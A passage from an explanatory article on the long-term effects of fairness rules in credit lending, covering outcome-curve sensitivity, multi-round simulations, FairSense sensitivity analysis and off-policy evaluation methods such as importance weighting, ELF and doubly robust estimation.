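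The simulation also relaxes the theory's assumption that equal scores mean equal chances of repayment. In the data, Black borrowers repay less often than white borrowers with the same score, so Liu and colleagues let the chance of repayment at a given score differ by race. They suggest that the scores may measure the two groups differently.

### Changing the assumed numbers

The verdict on the low band depends on a few of the chosen inputs. Let d be the number of points a default costs and k the number a rejection costs. With a 60% chance of repayment, the effect of approving someone rather than rejecting her is

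Δ = 0.60 × 75 − 0.40 × d + k = 45 − 0.4d + k

With d = 150 and k = 0, this is −15. It turns positive if a default lowers the score by less than 112.5 points, or if a rejection lowers it by more than 15. Smaller changes in both can also make it positive. For example, it is +1 if a default lowers the score by 130 points and a rejection lowers it by 8.

| Assumption | Low band | Middle band | High band |
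| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original: +75, −150, rejection 0 | −15 | +7.5 | +41.3 |
| Default costs 112.5 | 0 | +18.8 | +46.9 |
| Default costs 87 | +10.2 | +26.4 | +50.7 |
| Rejection costs 15 | 0 | +22.5 | +56.3 |
| Rejection costs 50 | +35 | +57.5 | +91.3 |
| Repayment adds only 37.5 | −37.5 | −18.8 | +9.4 |

The high band gains in every row. The low band's result changes sign easily, and the middle band's does too if repayment adds half as much as Liu and colleagues assumed. The results are therefore most uncertain for the people a fairness rule would newly approve.

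The 87-point loss comes from *Credit Score Impacts from Past Due Student Loan Payments* (2025), a post on the New York Fed's Liberty Street Economics blog. Between 2016 and 2019, borrowers with scores below 620 lost an average of 87 points in the quarter when a student loan was first reported as 90 days late, and those with scores between 620 and 659 lost 143. The expected effect of approval is +10.2 points if the low band lies below 620 and −12.2 if it lies between 620 and 659. Like the New York Fed's later figures, these are before-and-after comparisons for one kind of debt, though these use the same 90-day mark as the simulation.

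In their paper on selective labels, Valdrighi and colleagues use different numbers for what they describe as the same dynamics. They sort the FICO data into ten score classes and move a borrower up one class if she repays and down one if she defaults. Because the steps are equal, she breaks even at a repayment chance of 1/2 instead of 2/3, so the low band gains a fifth of a class on average. Liu's public code repository, *delayedimpact*, includes the notebook that draws the original FICO figures, so anyone can redraw them with other penalties.

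### If rejection has an effect

Liu and colleagues show in a footnote how to include an effect of rejection. Write Δₚ(x) for the average change after approval and Δₙ(x) for the average change after rejection. The group's average then changes by

Δμⱼ(τ) = Σₓ πⱼ(x) [τⱼ(x) Δₚ(x) + (1 − τⱼ(x)) Δₙ(x)]

This replaces Δ in the original formula with Δₚ − Δₙ and shifts the outcome curve up or down by a constant. The results hold unchanged if Δₚ − Δₙ rises with the score and the profit-maximizing policy does not lower the group's average.

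That last condition excludes some cases, such as one in which each rejection lowers a group A member's score by 20 points. The group's average then falls by 20 points if the bank lends to nobody, by 8.4 if it approves the top 30% and by 4.9 if it approves everyone. Every selection rate counts as active harm, even though lending more always makes the fall smaller. Relative harm is still useful here because it compares one policy with another.

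A rejection would have to lead to about two to four further hard inquiries, the records of lenders' credit checks, to lower an applicant's credit score by more than 15 points. *FairSense* (2025), a paper on testing the long-term fairness of machine-learning systems, describes rejected applicants who apply elsewhere and collect several such inquiries. According to FICO's consumer website, myFICO, one more inquiry lowers most people's scores by less than five points, while another myFICO page gives an average of five to ten. The inquiry for the original application isn't part of the effect of rejection, because approved applicants have it too. Even two to four further inquiries may not be enough for car loans, student loans and mortgages, since recent FICO versions count inquiries of the same type within 45 days as one.

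Inquiries alone will therefore rarely change the conclusion. A larger harm would have to come from going without the loan, for example if people fall behind on other bills. Unlike the one-step model, studies that compare similar people with and without credit can measure this harm.

### When a fairer policy is better for both sides

In *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, from November 2026, Valdrighi and colleagues use adapted versions of these dynamics to ask a more optimistic question. Their lender minimizes

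(1 − λ) × lender's loss + λ × unfairness

where λ is the weight it gives to fairness. They calculate the best policy for each of 200 weights using current applicants. They then apply each policy to 500,000 simulated applicants, update the scores, and apply the same policy again to the changed population. A higher weight beats a lower one if it leaves neither the lender's loss nor unfairness worse in the new population and improves at least one of them.

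This can happen because of applicants near the lender's break-even point. A loan to such an applicant earns nothing on average today. If she repays, her score rises and she comes back as a profitable customer. If she defaults, the lender rejects her next time and loses nothing further. For a lender that counts only the results of loans it makes, the expected future gain from approving her is

cost of a default × (α⁺ − c̄)

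where c̄ is the break-even chance of repayment and α⁺ is her chance of repaying again after a first success. In the main simulation, a default costs five times what a repaid loan earns, so c̄ is 0.83. If one repayment would raise her chance to 0.90, approving her is worth 5 × 0.067, or a third of the profit on a repaid loan.

The result holds most easily under what the paper calls Rawlsian fairness, where the goal is to improve the worse-off group's position and neither group's selection rate ever falls. Under egalitarian fairness, the goal is to close the gap between the groups, and the lender can do this partly by rejecting more people from the better-off group. This benefits both sides only if the lender gains more from the disadvantaged group than it loses from the other. It did not benefit both sides in the FICO simulation, where the cutoff for white applicants rose from about 600 to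 700 and the lender's later loss was lowest when it gave fairness no weight.

Under Rawlsian fairness, every weight below a certain minimum was worse than some higher weight. Valdrighi and colleagues kept the default penalty at 150 points, set the rejection penalty at 50 and tried three values for repayment. The two break-even columns below follow from those numbers.

| Points for repayment | Minimum fairness weight | Cutoff for Black applicants, down from about 655 | Borrower's break-even chance if rejection costs 0 | Break-even chance if rejection costs 50 |
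| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 37.5 | 0.09 | 620 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| 75 | 0.19 | 580 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| 150 | 0.27 | 550 | 0.50 | 0.33 |

These findings are compatible with the warnings of Liu and colleagues, who find harm when a rule requires full equality and takes the bank well past the peak of the outcome curve. A small fairness weight moves the cutoff slightly below the one the lender would choose for itself. This raises the approval rate slightly above the profit-maximizing rate, where the outcome curve is normally still rising.

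The papers also measure benefit differently. Liu and colleagues use a group's average score. In their simulations, Valdrighi and colleagues use how often the lender rejects the group's members, so a loan can count as a benefit even if it lowers the borrower's expected score. The 50-point penalty for rejection makes loans look better for borrowers, since it alone moves the low band from −15 to +35. It doesn't enter the formula for the lender's gain, because a rejected applicant costs this lender nothing, whatever happens to her score.

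The lender's gain depends on a different assumption, that a higher score after repayment means a higher chance of repaying next time. If repayment improves the borrower's record without making her a safer customer, the gain disappears. The comparison also leaves out the profit the lender gives up in the first round. That loss is close to zero for applicants just below the break-even point, but it could be large when the cutoff falls from 655 to 550.

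Valdrighi and colleagues also warn about how the lender measures its loss. In an extreme case, they assumed that default lowered an applicant's score by 150 points and that repayment and rejection left it unchanged. A lender that judged itself by accuracy, counting both defaults and wrongful rejections as errors, then did better when it gave some weight to fairness. The extra loans led to defaults, which made the defaulters less likely to repay, so more of the lender's later rejections were correct. Meanwhile, Black applicants' average chance of repaying fell.

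### What the model can tell a lender

Liu and colleagues defend their approach mainly as a way to find out what is possible. Fairness rules were intuitively appealing, and they wanted a rigorous argument for or against that intuition. A single consistent example in which demographic parity lowers a group's average score refutes the claim that parity always helps, even if the example doesn't describe a real bank. They also argue that nobody can predict a fairness rule's effects without carefully modelling what happens to people afterward. On this view, the model is useful because it shows the need to measure the effects of repayment, default and, in some settings, rejection.

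Chouldechova and Roth's warning about models that are sensitive to their exact assumptions applies to this one too. They agree that such models show the need to consider long-term dynamics, but write that the models "do not provide robust guidance for how to navigate them". The three-band calculation supports them. If the penalty for default changes, the theorems remain true as long as their conditions still hold, but the advice to a particular lender may change. Liu and colleagues overstate their evidence when they write that some of their results "hold empirically" for the FICO scores, because the score changes were not in the data.

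Liu and colleagues propose an alternative to fairness rules in which a bank directly maximizes the disadvantaged group's average score, subject to a limit on how much profit it gives up. The best policy is again a cutoff. The bank lends up to the peak of the outcome curve or until it reaches its profit limit, whichever comes first. They say this policy's value as a basis for regulation depends on how accurate the outcome model is. For group A in the example, the peak is at a selection rate of 30% if the default penalty is 150 points, but at 100% if the penalty is 87 points, because all three bands then gain from loans.

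## Simulations over many rounds of decisions

The one-step model ends once the first borrowers have repaid or defaulted, so researchers usually study later rounds with simulations.

A simulation starts from a state, typically the distribution of scores in each group. A decision rule, such as a cutoff, picks who gets a loan. A transition rule then gives each person a new score, which depends on her old score, the decision and whether she repaid. The new scores form the next state, and the cycle repeats. If a share μₜ(x) of a group has score x in round t, then

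μₜ₊₁(k) = Σₓ μₜ(x) P(k | x)

where P(k | x) is the probability that someone with score x has score k one round later. This probability combines the lender's decision rule, people's chances of repaying and the effect of each outcome on the score. The lender chooses the first and can estimate the second for people it approves. The third contains the same unknown as the impact function, so researchers usually take the starting scores from real data and assume the transition rule.

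### A small error over three rounds

Suppose a group's average score is 640. Each round of lending really raises it by 5 points, but the analyst assumes 8. The size of the error after three rounds depends on what happens to earlier gains. Let K be the fraction of them that carries over into the next round:

next average = 640 + K × (current average − 640) + effect of this round's lending

Gains persist if K = 1, compound if K is above 1, and fade if K is below 1. They could compound because a better credit score brings cheaper loans that are easier to repay, or fade because old repayments drop off the credit record.

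| | K = 0.5 | K = 1 | K = 1.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Round 1, simulated and true | 648 and 645 | 648 and 645 | 648 and 645 |
| Round 2, simulated and true | 652 and 647.5 | 656 and 650 | 660 and 652.5 |
| Round 3, simulated and true | 654 and 648.75 | 664 and 655 | 678 and 663.75 |
| Error after 3 rounds | 5.25 | 9 | 14.25 |
| Error after 10 rounds | 6 | 30 | 340 |

An error of 340 points is more than half the FICO scale, so real gains could not compound at that rate for ten rounds. But an analyst who doesn't know K can't tell whether a three-point error will stay small.

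Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, prove a general version. If a model is off by at most e in any single round, then after n rounds it is off by at most

e × (1 + K + K² + … + Kⁿ⁻¹)

Here K is the largest factor by which one round can multiply the distance between two states. The bound is exact for linear systems without randomness, like the one in the table. If K is below 1, the error never exceeds e / (1 − K), which is 6 points in the example. *SJEPA* (2026) includes a version of the bound that allows for an error in the starting state and multiplies that error by at most K each round. When K is below 1, the effect of a mistake about today's scores therefore shrinks toward zero, but a mistake about the effect of loans can permanently shift the long-run result.

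The theorem of Asadi and colleagues assumes a fixed sequence of decisions, but when decisions depend on a cutoff, a small error in a simulated score can also change the decision. If an applicant's real score is 648, her simulated score is 651, and the cutoff is 650, she gets a loan only in the simulation. With the earlier score changes of +75 or −150 points, her simulated score then becomes 726 or 501, while her real score stays at 648 if rejection has no effect.

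*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that the more a program plans in a flawed model, the more it may exploit the model's errors. A search for the lending rule that raises scores most will therefore tend to favour applicants whose gains the model overestimates.

### One fairness rule, two opposite results

*How Do Fair Decisions Fare in Long-term Qualification?* (Zhang, Tu and colleagues, 2020) studies whether fairness rules bring two groups closer together in the long run. Each person in the model is either qualified or unqualified. In lending, being qualified means that she would repay. The lender sees only a score and maximizes its profit in the current round. Each person's chance of being qualified in the next round depends on her group, whether she is qualified now and the lender's decision.

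If αₜ is the qualified share of a group in round t, then

αₜ₊₁ = g₀ (1 − αₜ) + g₁ αₜ

Here g₀ is the chance that an unqualified person becomes qualified, and g₁ is the chance that a qualified person stays qualified. Both are averages over approved and rejected people, so they change when the lender moves its cutoff. The group is at an equilibrium when α stops changing. Zhang and colleagues prove that at least one equilibrium exists if the cutoffs vary continuously with the qualified shares and every transition probability is strictly between 0 and 1.

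Approval may give people resources that help them become or stay qualified, which the paper calls the "leg-up" effect, or it may lead them to make less effort, the "lack of motivation" effect. Suppose two groups have the same score distributions among their qualified members and among their unqualified members, and differ only in their transition probabilities. If the equilibrium is unique, demographic parity and equal opportunity never widen the long-run gap between them when the leg-up effect dominates, and never narrow it when lack of motivation dominates. In both cases, the group that was behind stays behind.

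A small example shows both. Two groups of equal size apply to a lender that loses as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan. Each person has a score x between 0 and 1, with density 2x among qualified people and 2(1 − x) among unqualified people.

| | Leg-up, group A | Leg-up, group B | Lack of motivation, group A | Lack of motivation, group B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Next-round chance if unqualified and rejected | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
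| If unqualified and approved | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| If qualified and rejected | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| If qualified and approved | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| Long-run qualified share, no fairness rule | 33.9% | 66.1% | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| Long-run qualified share, equal opportunity | 40.0% | 60.0% | 42.9% | 57.1% |

The two halves of the table use the same probabilities, with approval and rejection swapped. Without a fairness rule, the lender sets a higher cutoff for group A because fewer of its members are qualified, so an applicant from group A with a given score is less likely to be qualified. Equal opportunity here requires the same cutoff for both groups, so the lender approves more of group A and fewer of group B. This shrinks the gap from 32 to 20 percentage points if approval makes people more likely to be qualified, but widens it from 11 to 14 points if approval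 makes them less likely to be qualified.

Zhang and colleagues show that if two groups would have become equally qualified without any fairness rule but have different score distributions, imposing either demographic parity or equal opportunity makes their qualification rates diverge. They also consider groups with the same transition probabilities, where unqualified members of one group tend to score lower. If approval makes applicants more likely to be qualified later and repaid loans are profitable enough, equal opportunity narrows the gap in qualification rates. Demographic parity may either narrow the gap or reverse it, leaving the other group less qualified.

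In a simulation with FICO data, Zhang and colleagues found that parity generally led to more equal repayment rates than equal opportunity did. This looks more favourable to parity than the one-step simulation by Liu and colleagues, in which parity could lower Black borrowers' average score. But Zhang and colleagues assume the leg-up effect in their FICO runs, so approval never makes anyone less likely to be qualified, which rules out the harm Liu and colleagues found. To support the assumption, Zhang and colleagues cite research in which training and leadership within borrower groups improved repayment, but this doesn't show the effect of a loan by itself.

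In simulations based on criminal records, Zhang and colleagues found that qualification rates oscillated rather than converging in 29% of the transition settings where lack of motivation dominated, when the decision-maker used the policy that was optimal in each round. In lending, for example, a rise in the qualified share leads the lender to lower its cutoff, the extra approvals reduce the qualified share, and the lender raises its cutoff again. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that transition probabilities can be extremely hard to measure and that small changes in them sometimes reverse the conclusion.

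### Two simulators and the profit-maximizing lender

In February 2020, Google released *ML-fairness-gym*, an early general tool for simulating repeated decisions. It connects a decision-maker, such as a bank, to a simulated environment that responds to each decision (Srinivasan, 2020). D'Amour and colleagues used it in *Fairness Is Not Static* (2020) to run the lending problem of Liu and colleagues over many rounds.

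A bank that followed equal opportunity sometimes set a lower cutoff for the disadvantaged group than a profit-maximizing bank would have. The extra defaults widened the gap in credit scores between the groups. But the disadvantaged group also received significantly more loans, so Srinivasan notes that the verdict on equal opportunity depends on whether one measures welfare by credit scores or by access to credit.

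The study also found that satisfying equal opportunity in every round doesn't guarantee it overall. Suppose a bank approves 50% of the people who would repay in the first year and 90% in the second, in both groups. If group 1 has 80 people who would repay in the first year and 20 in the second, the bank approves 58 of the 100. If group 2 has 20 and then 80, the bank approves 82. An auditor who pools the two years will find a gap of 24 percentage points.

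*Simulating Eutopia* (Palit, Das and colleagues, 2026) simulated lending to 12,000 men and 12,000 women, with starting wealth based on census income data. By the end, the average wealth gap was about 1,087 under a policy trained for equal opportunity and 1,181 under one trained only for profit. The paper contrasts this result with that of D'Amour and colleagues, who found long-term harm from the equal-opportunity lender but not from the profit-maximizing one. A third policy, which penalized the wealth gap directly, reduced it to about 47 and kept two-thirds of the maximum profit.

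The two simulators differ in their transition rules. Default lowers a borrower's score in ML-fairness-gym but leaves her wealth unchanged in Eutopia. No loan in Eutopia can make anyone poorer, so lending too much cannot hurt borrowers. The gap grows in Eutopia because wealth and past approvals also affect who applies. Under equal opportunity, men eventually filed four times as many applications as women. Neither transition rule was tested against what happened to real borrowers, so we can't tell from their disagreement which is closer to the truth. Palit and colleagues present Eutopia as a test-bed rather than a universal recipe.

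Such disagreements are hard to trace when every study uses its own simulation model. Creager and colleagues (2019) observe that papers in this field usually propose a model for one domain, show that a baseline policy becomes unfair in it, and offer a fairer policy. They suggest writing the models as causal diagrams in a common format. This would make structural differences easier to see, but the parameter values would still have to come from elsewhere.

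### Choosing the long-run state first

In *Designing Long-term Group Fair Policies in Dynamical Systems*, Rateike, Valera and Forré (2024) use an optimizer to search for a single fixed policy that leads to the long-run outcomes a policymaker has specified. In their main example, a bank maximizes long-run profit while keeping the equal-opportunity gap at or below 0.01.

The method treats each group's scores as a Markov chain, a process in which the next state depends only on the current one. A policy is acceptable only if people can eventually move from any score to any other and the scores don't follow a fixed cycle. By a standard theorem, a group's scores then converge to the same long-run distribution from any starting point. A one-time subsidy that raises everyone's score therefore has no permanent effect in this model, but changing the lending policy, the cost of credit or what rejected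 applicants do next can alter the long-run distribution.

To use the method, a bank needs each group's share of the population and the chance of repayment at each score. It also needs the probability of every possible next score, given the current score, the decision and whether the person would repay. These transition probabilities may differ by group. The bank doesn't need to know the initial distribution of scores. The transition probabilities are the hardest input to estimate, because this requires records that follow people over time, including people the bank rejected. The FICO and criminal-records datasets that Rateike and colleagues used don't show how individuals change over time, so they assumed the transition probabilities.

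They also tested what happens if the policymaker has to estimate the probabilities. They generated a history of past decisions from 5,278 criminal records and an assumed transition rule, estimated the probabilities from that history, and used them to compute a policy. They then ran the policy under the same assumed rule.

| Source of the probabilities | Long-run utility | Long-run unfairness (target: at most 0.01) |
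| --- | --- | --- |
| Known exactly | 0.0489 | 0.0089 |
| Estimated from the history | 0.0486 | 0.0697 |
| Estimated, then updated with new data over 10 rounds | 0.0486 | 0.0103 |

With estimated probabilities, unfairness was about seven times the target while utility, the paper's measure of profit, hardly changed, so a bank that watched only its profits would not have noticed the problem. The test was also relatively easy because the data came from the kind of process the method assumes, with fixed transition probabilities.

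### Varying the assumptions

*FairSense* handles uncertain parameters by simulating many combinations of their possible values, called configurations. The user lists the possible values for each uncertain parameter, including both the system's own settings and the environment's responses. The program simulates a configuration repeatedly until random variation in the average result is small, and records how much unfairness rises above its initial level. It then fits a regression to identify which parameters, and which pairs of parameters, account for the differences between configurations. This is a global sensitivity analysis.

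The lending study combined two decision rules (profit maximization and equal opportunity), eight values for how the bank weighs losses against profits, four score gains for repayment, four penalties for default and three patterns of score change. This gave 768 configurations and 6,844 simulated histories. Unfairness, measured as the difference in approval rates between white and Black applicants, rose by more than 5% on average in around 45% of the configurations, and by at least 10% in around 17%.

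| Parameter | Share of variation explained (η²) |
| --- | --- |
| Decision rule | 76.5% |
| Bank's weighing of losses | 8.7% |
| Decision rule and weighing of losses together | 8.7% |
| Penalty for default | 1.4% |
| Decision rule and penalty for default together | 1.4% |

Profit maximization increased unfairness much less than equal opportunity did. The FairSense team points out that this agrees with the warning by Liu and colleagues about equal opportunity. But the agreement is weak evidence about real lending, because the team took its lending environment from earlier work, including that of Liu and colleagues, and used the same credit data.

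The figures of 45% and 17% are shares of configurations, each counted once whether or not its numbers are plausible, so they are not probabilities. Adding more configurations with harsh default penalties could change both figures without any new information about borrowers.

### What a sensitivity ranking means

A sensitivity analysis is most useful for deciding what to measure. In FairSense's study of predictive policing, the share of crimes that police discover outside the predicted hotspots explained 69% of the variation in unfairness. A police department that wants to predict the long-term effects of such a system should try to estimate that share before refining the rest of the model. Likewise, given the lending result, a bank that cares about equal approval rates should settle its decision rule before trying to determine the exact default penalty.

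The ranking might differ for a bank that cares about borrowers' finances. FairSense's repayment gains range from 8 to 20 points and its default penalties from 16 to 40. A borrower with a 60% chance of repaying gains 5.6 points on average under the most favourable combination of these values and loses 11.2 under the least favourable. The default penalty therefore strongly affects whether a loan helps her, even though it explains little of the variation in approval rates.

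The ranges matter as much as the outcome. Newman, Naha and colleagues (2025), in *Global sensitivity analysis workflows and rankings*, call their specification particularly critical. The low-band formula from the one-step model shows why:

Δ = 45 − 0.4d + k

Suppose the default penalty d is equally likely to be anywhere from 130 to 170, and the rejection penalty k anywhere from 0 to 10. The default penalty then explains 72% of the variance in Δ. If k can go up to 50, the default penalty explains only 9%, because the analyst is less certain about the rejection penalty while the assumptions about default stay the same.

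*Uncertainty quantification in mechanics* (2026) notes that variance carries no information about asymmetry or the tails of a distribution, and that variance-based rankings are harder to interpret when inputs are correlated. In lending, variance could therefore understate the importance of a parameter that makes little difference in most configurations but causes severe harm in a few. Repayment gains and default penalties may also be correlated, because both depend on how much weight a scoring system gives to recent behaviour.

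A sensitivity analysis also can't measure the effect of a mechanism that the model leaves out. If no configuration lets rejected applicants borrow elsewhere, the analysis can't show that competing lenders matter. *Uncertainty assessment of spatial dynamic microsimulations* (2025) found that, in a simulation of employment in Germany, modeling choices such as which data to use for estimation had more influence than randomness within the simulation. Neither more runs nor larger samples reduced the influence of those choices.

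The FairSense team suggests monitoring a system after deployment and correcting the simulation when it disagrees with the observed data. This works for errors that show up in the monitored data, but Parikh, Levin-Konigsberg and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration and Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator*, study errors that stay hidden. In their example, a shop that always sells out of its usual order can't tell whether a larger order would have sold too. They prove that if conditions drift only for an action the current policy never takes, updating the simulator from that policy's data doesn't help, and the loss compared with the best fixed policy grows with the square of the time the system runs. A lender with a strict cutoff has the same problem with the people it always rejects, however often it updates its simulation.

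## Estimates from recorded decisions

Records in which similar people got different decisions are more informative than those of a lender with a strict cutoff. A loan fund that runs short of money may draw lots among equally qualified applicants, and caseworkers at an employment office may send similar jobseekers to different courses. An analyst can use such records to estimate how people would have fared under a rule that nobody has tried. Researchers call this off-policy evaluation.

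### Reweighting the old decisions

Suppose 1,000 people with about the same score applied for a loan, and the lender approved 200 of them at random. Two years later, the approved applicants save 12% of their income on average, and the rejected ones save 8%. The lender is considering a rule that would approve 80% of such applicants.

The new rule would approve 800 of these people instead of 200, so each approved person in the records has to represent four. It would reject 200 instead of 800, so each rejected person counts for a quarter. *Importance weighting* does this by giving each record i the weight

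wᵢ = (chance of the recorded decision under the new rule) / (chance of it under the old rule)

Here the weights are 0.80 / 0.20 = 4 for approved applicants and 0.20 / 0.80 = 0.25 for rejected ones. The estimated average under the new rule is

(1/n) Σᵢ wᵢYᵢ = (200 × 4 × 12 + 800 × 0.25 × 8) / 1,000 = 11.2

The average under the old rule was 8.8, so the new rule would raise it by 2.4 points. The impact function gives the same answer. Δ is 12 − 8 = 4 points at this score, the new rule approves another 60% of the applicants, and 0.6 × 4 = 2.4.

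If the chance of approval varies with the score, each record gets its own weight. Only the old rule has to have been partly random, so the new rule can be a strict cutoff, with approval chances of 0 and 1.

The estimate is credible because the lottery makes the lender's records equivalent to those of a randomized trial, even if nobody planned one. The same calculation can be badly wrong when a person chose whom to approve. In the earlier example, a loan officer approved 50 of 100 applicants with a score of 640, favouring those with steady jobs, which the files did not record. To evaluate a rule that approves everyone, an analyst would give each approved applicant a weight of 2 and each rejected one a weight of 0. The estimated average gain would be 11.6 points, but the true average is 3.5, because half of the applicants would gain 17 points and the other half would lose 10.

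### When the old rule rarely approved anyone

Large weights make the estimate noisy. Suppose the old rule approved each of the 1,000 applicants independently with probability p, and that savings rates have a standard deviation of 10 points among both approved and rejected applicants. The estimate's standard error, the typical size of its chance error, then depends heavily on p.

| Old chance of approval | Expected approvals | Weight of an approved applicant | Standard error of the estimate |
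| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 500 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| 20% | 200 | 4 | 0.8 |
| 5% | 50 | 16 | 1.7 |
| 1% | 10 | 80 | 3.9 |
| 0.1% | 1 | 800 | 12.5 |
| 0% | 0 | Undefined | No valid estimate |

When p is small, the variance is roughly 0.8² × (12² + 10²) / (1,000p), so halving the old approval rate doubles the variance. At a 1% approval rate, the standard error is about as large as the effect of the loan, and a single approved applicant who saves 30% of her income instead of 12% raises the estimate by 1.4 points.

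If the old rule approved nobody, the weight for approval would be 0.80 / 0. A program might still run without an error, because it calculates weights only for decisions that appear in the records. It would give each of the 1,000 rejected applicants a weight of 0.20 / 1 and report an average of 0.20 × 8 = 1.6, as if the 800 people whom the new rule approves would save nothing. Checking the average weight can reveal the problem, because it should be about 1 but is 0.2 here.

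In practice, applicants often have zero chance of receiving one of the possible decisions. Raji, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bridging Predictions and Interventions* that automated systems usually compute their scores from recorded features without randomness, which violates overlap.

### A classifier with a built-in test

*Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* presents ELF (Enforcing Long-term Fairness), an algorithm that uses importance weighting to train a new classifier from records of what happened after past decisions. Unlike the one-step model and the simulations, ELF needs no assumption about how many points a repayment or a default is worth.

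Each record contains an applicant's features, her group, the outcome that the classifier tries to predict, the old classifier's prediction and the delayed impact, such as her savings rate two years later. ELF also needs the probability with which the old classifier made each prediction. In lending, the outcome to predict is repayment, which a lender would have trouble supplying for applicants it rejected. The test for delayed impact doesn't require repayment data, but training an accurate classifier does.

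The user then states a requirement, such as that the average later savings rate in group A must not fall below its level τ under the old classifier. ELF writes this as

g = τ − E[later savings rate under the new classifier | group A]

and requires g to be zero or less. The user also sets δ, the highest acceptable probability that ELF returns a classifier that breaks the requirement.

ELF first splits the records in two. It searches the first part for an accurate classifier that seems likely to meet the requirement. Because a search through many classifiers on the same data tends to find one that only looks good by luck, ELF doubles the margin of error at this stage. It then tests the chosen candidate on the second part, which the search did not use. For each member of group A there, it computes τ − wᵢYᵢ, and from these values it calculates an upper confidence bound on g:

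U = average + t × s / √m

Here m is the number of group members in the test data, s is the standard deviation of their values, and t comes from Student's t distribution and depends on δ. If U is above zero, ELF returns "No Solution Found" instead of a classifier.

Suppose δ is 10% and the test data are the 1,000 applicants from the example, all from group A. The multiplier t is about 1.28. With an old approval chance of 20%, the lower bound on the new average is 11.2 − 1.28 × 0.81 = 10.2, which is above the old average of 8.8, so the candidate passes. With an old approval chance of 1%, the old average is 8.0 and the lower bound is 11.2 − 1.28 × 3.94 = 6.2, so ELF would return no solution even though the new rule is better.

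The ELF paper proves that ELF returns a classifier that breaks the requirement with probability at most δ, and that with enough data it will find a suitable classifier if one exists. The t-based bound is exact only if the average is normally distributed, and the normal distribution is a poor approximation when the result depends on ten heavily weighted people. Hoeffding's inequality gives a bound without assuming normality, but it requires known limits on the weighted outcomes.

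The estimates themselves depend on three assumptions:

- Among people with the same features, predictions do not depend on their group or on the outcome to be predicted.
- The delayed impact of a prediction is the same whichever classifier made it.
- The new classifier never makes a prediction that the old one had no chance of making for that person.

The loan officer who favours steady jobs violates the first assumption, because her decisions depend on job stability, which predicts repayment but is missing from the features. The second could fail if the new rule approved so many people that the loans became less valuable to each of them. The ELF team considers the third easy to satisfy, since many classifiers, including most neural networks, give every answer a nonzero probability. But a bank rarely draws its decisions at random from those probabilities. If the network gives an applicant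 a 70% chance of repaying and the bank approves everyone above 50%, that applicant is certain to be approved, and the third assumption fails for any new rule that might reject them.

The guarantee also requires stationarity, meaning that the world does not change between data collection and deployment. This condition is hard to meet when outcomes take years to appear.

### The foster-care experiments

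The ELF team tested the algorithm on records of young people in the American foster-care system. The classifier used five features about work and education to predict who would have a full-time job after leaving care. The features came from real records, but the researchers resampled the job labels so that employment depended on both race and the features. They also simulated the delayed impact:

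- for white youth, α × prediction + (1 − α) × a random number averaging 2
- for Black youth, α × prediction + (1 − α) × a random number averaging 1

The prediction is 1 for a job and 0 for no job, and α sets how strongly the prediction affects the person's later life. The new classifier had to leave neither racial group worse off on average than the old one did, with δ set to 10% for each group.

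In 500 trials with α = 0.9, ELF never returned a classifier that broke the requirement. The other methods were ordinary logistic regression and methods that enforce rules such as demographic parity, and none of them used the delayed-impact data. Their classifiers always broke the requirement for Black youth, and those from several methods also always broke it for white youth. With 1,000 training records, ELF's accuracy was 83%, against more than 90% for the others, but the gap shrank with more data. With 4,096 records, ELF returned a classifier in 91% of trials. It returned one less often when α was small, because a weak effect is harder to distinguish from noise.

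These results confirm that the statistical guarantee works when its assumptions hold, but they aren't evidence of how predictions affect foster youth. In the simulation, a positive prediction raises everyone's outcome by α, so apart from chance, the requirement amounts to giving each racial group at least as many positive predictions as before. Real loans would be a harder test because they help some borrowers and harm others.

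### Combining weights with a model of outcomes

A second kind of estimate comes from fitting a model to the recorded outcomes and using it to predict what would happen under the new rule. It is less noisy than weighting, but it is unreliable for people unlike those in the data. Creager, Madras and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Modeling for Fairness in Dynamical Systems*, combine the two in what statisticians call a doubly robust estimate:

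average of [ predicted outcome under the new rule + wᵢ × (Yᵢ − predicted outcome under the recorded decision) ]

Suppose the model in the savings example wrongly predicts 11 for approved applicants and correctly predicts 8 for rejected ones. Its prediction for the new rule is 0.8 × 11 + 0.2 × 8 = 10.4. Approved applicants actually saved 1 point more than predicted. They make up a fifth of the records and each has a weight of 4, so the correction is 0.2 × 4 × 1 = 0.8 and the corrected estimate is 11.2. If the model is right but the analyst has the wrong approval chances, the prediction errors average zero and the estimate is again 11.2. The method fails if the model and the approval chances are both wrong.

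To decide what the model and the weights must take into account, Creager and colleagues draw the lending model of Liu and colleagues as a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects. In this graph, only the applicant's group and score affect both the lender's decision and whether the applicant repays. Comparing people of the same group with the same score therefore removes all confounding. This comparison would not be enough in the case of the loan officer who also knew about steady jobs, which the graph leaves out.

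Creager and colleagues tested how well a bank could do if it knew only the graph and had to estimate the model's numbers. They simulated the records of a profit-maximizing bank and used them to predict the bank's profit under other cutoffs. The doubly robust estimate had smaller errors than the outcome model alone for both groups. The outcome model did worst at low cutoffs, where the old rule had approved few people. The bank could also use the doubly robust estimate to choose cutoffs that gave a better balance between profit and equal opportunity. Results for score changes were similar, as expected, because the simulator added a fixed number of points for repayment and subtracted a fixed number for default.

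The method requires an old policy that sometimes departs from its cutoff at random, which Creager and colleagues call "mildly stochastic". They also used the graph to simulate many rounds of lending in which both groups were wrongly given the same chance of repayment at each score. This error changed the bank's profit little but had a much larger effect on the groups' average score changes. A bank's estimates could therefore be accurate enough to predict its profit but not how its applicants' scores will change.

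### Predicting a gender gap before deployment

Employment offices in several countries use algorithms to predict who will stay unemployed for a long time. In Flanders, caseworkers contact people with the highest predicted risk first. A proposed Austrian system would concentrate support on people with middling job prospects, on the theory that courses do little for people whose prospects are very good or very bad. It also included a feature for care obligations, which could apply only to women and lowered their predicted chance of finding work.

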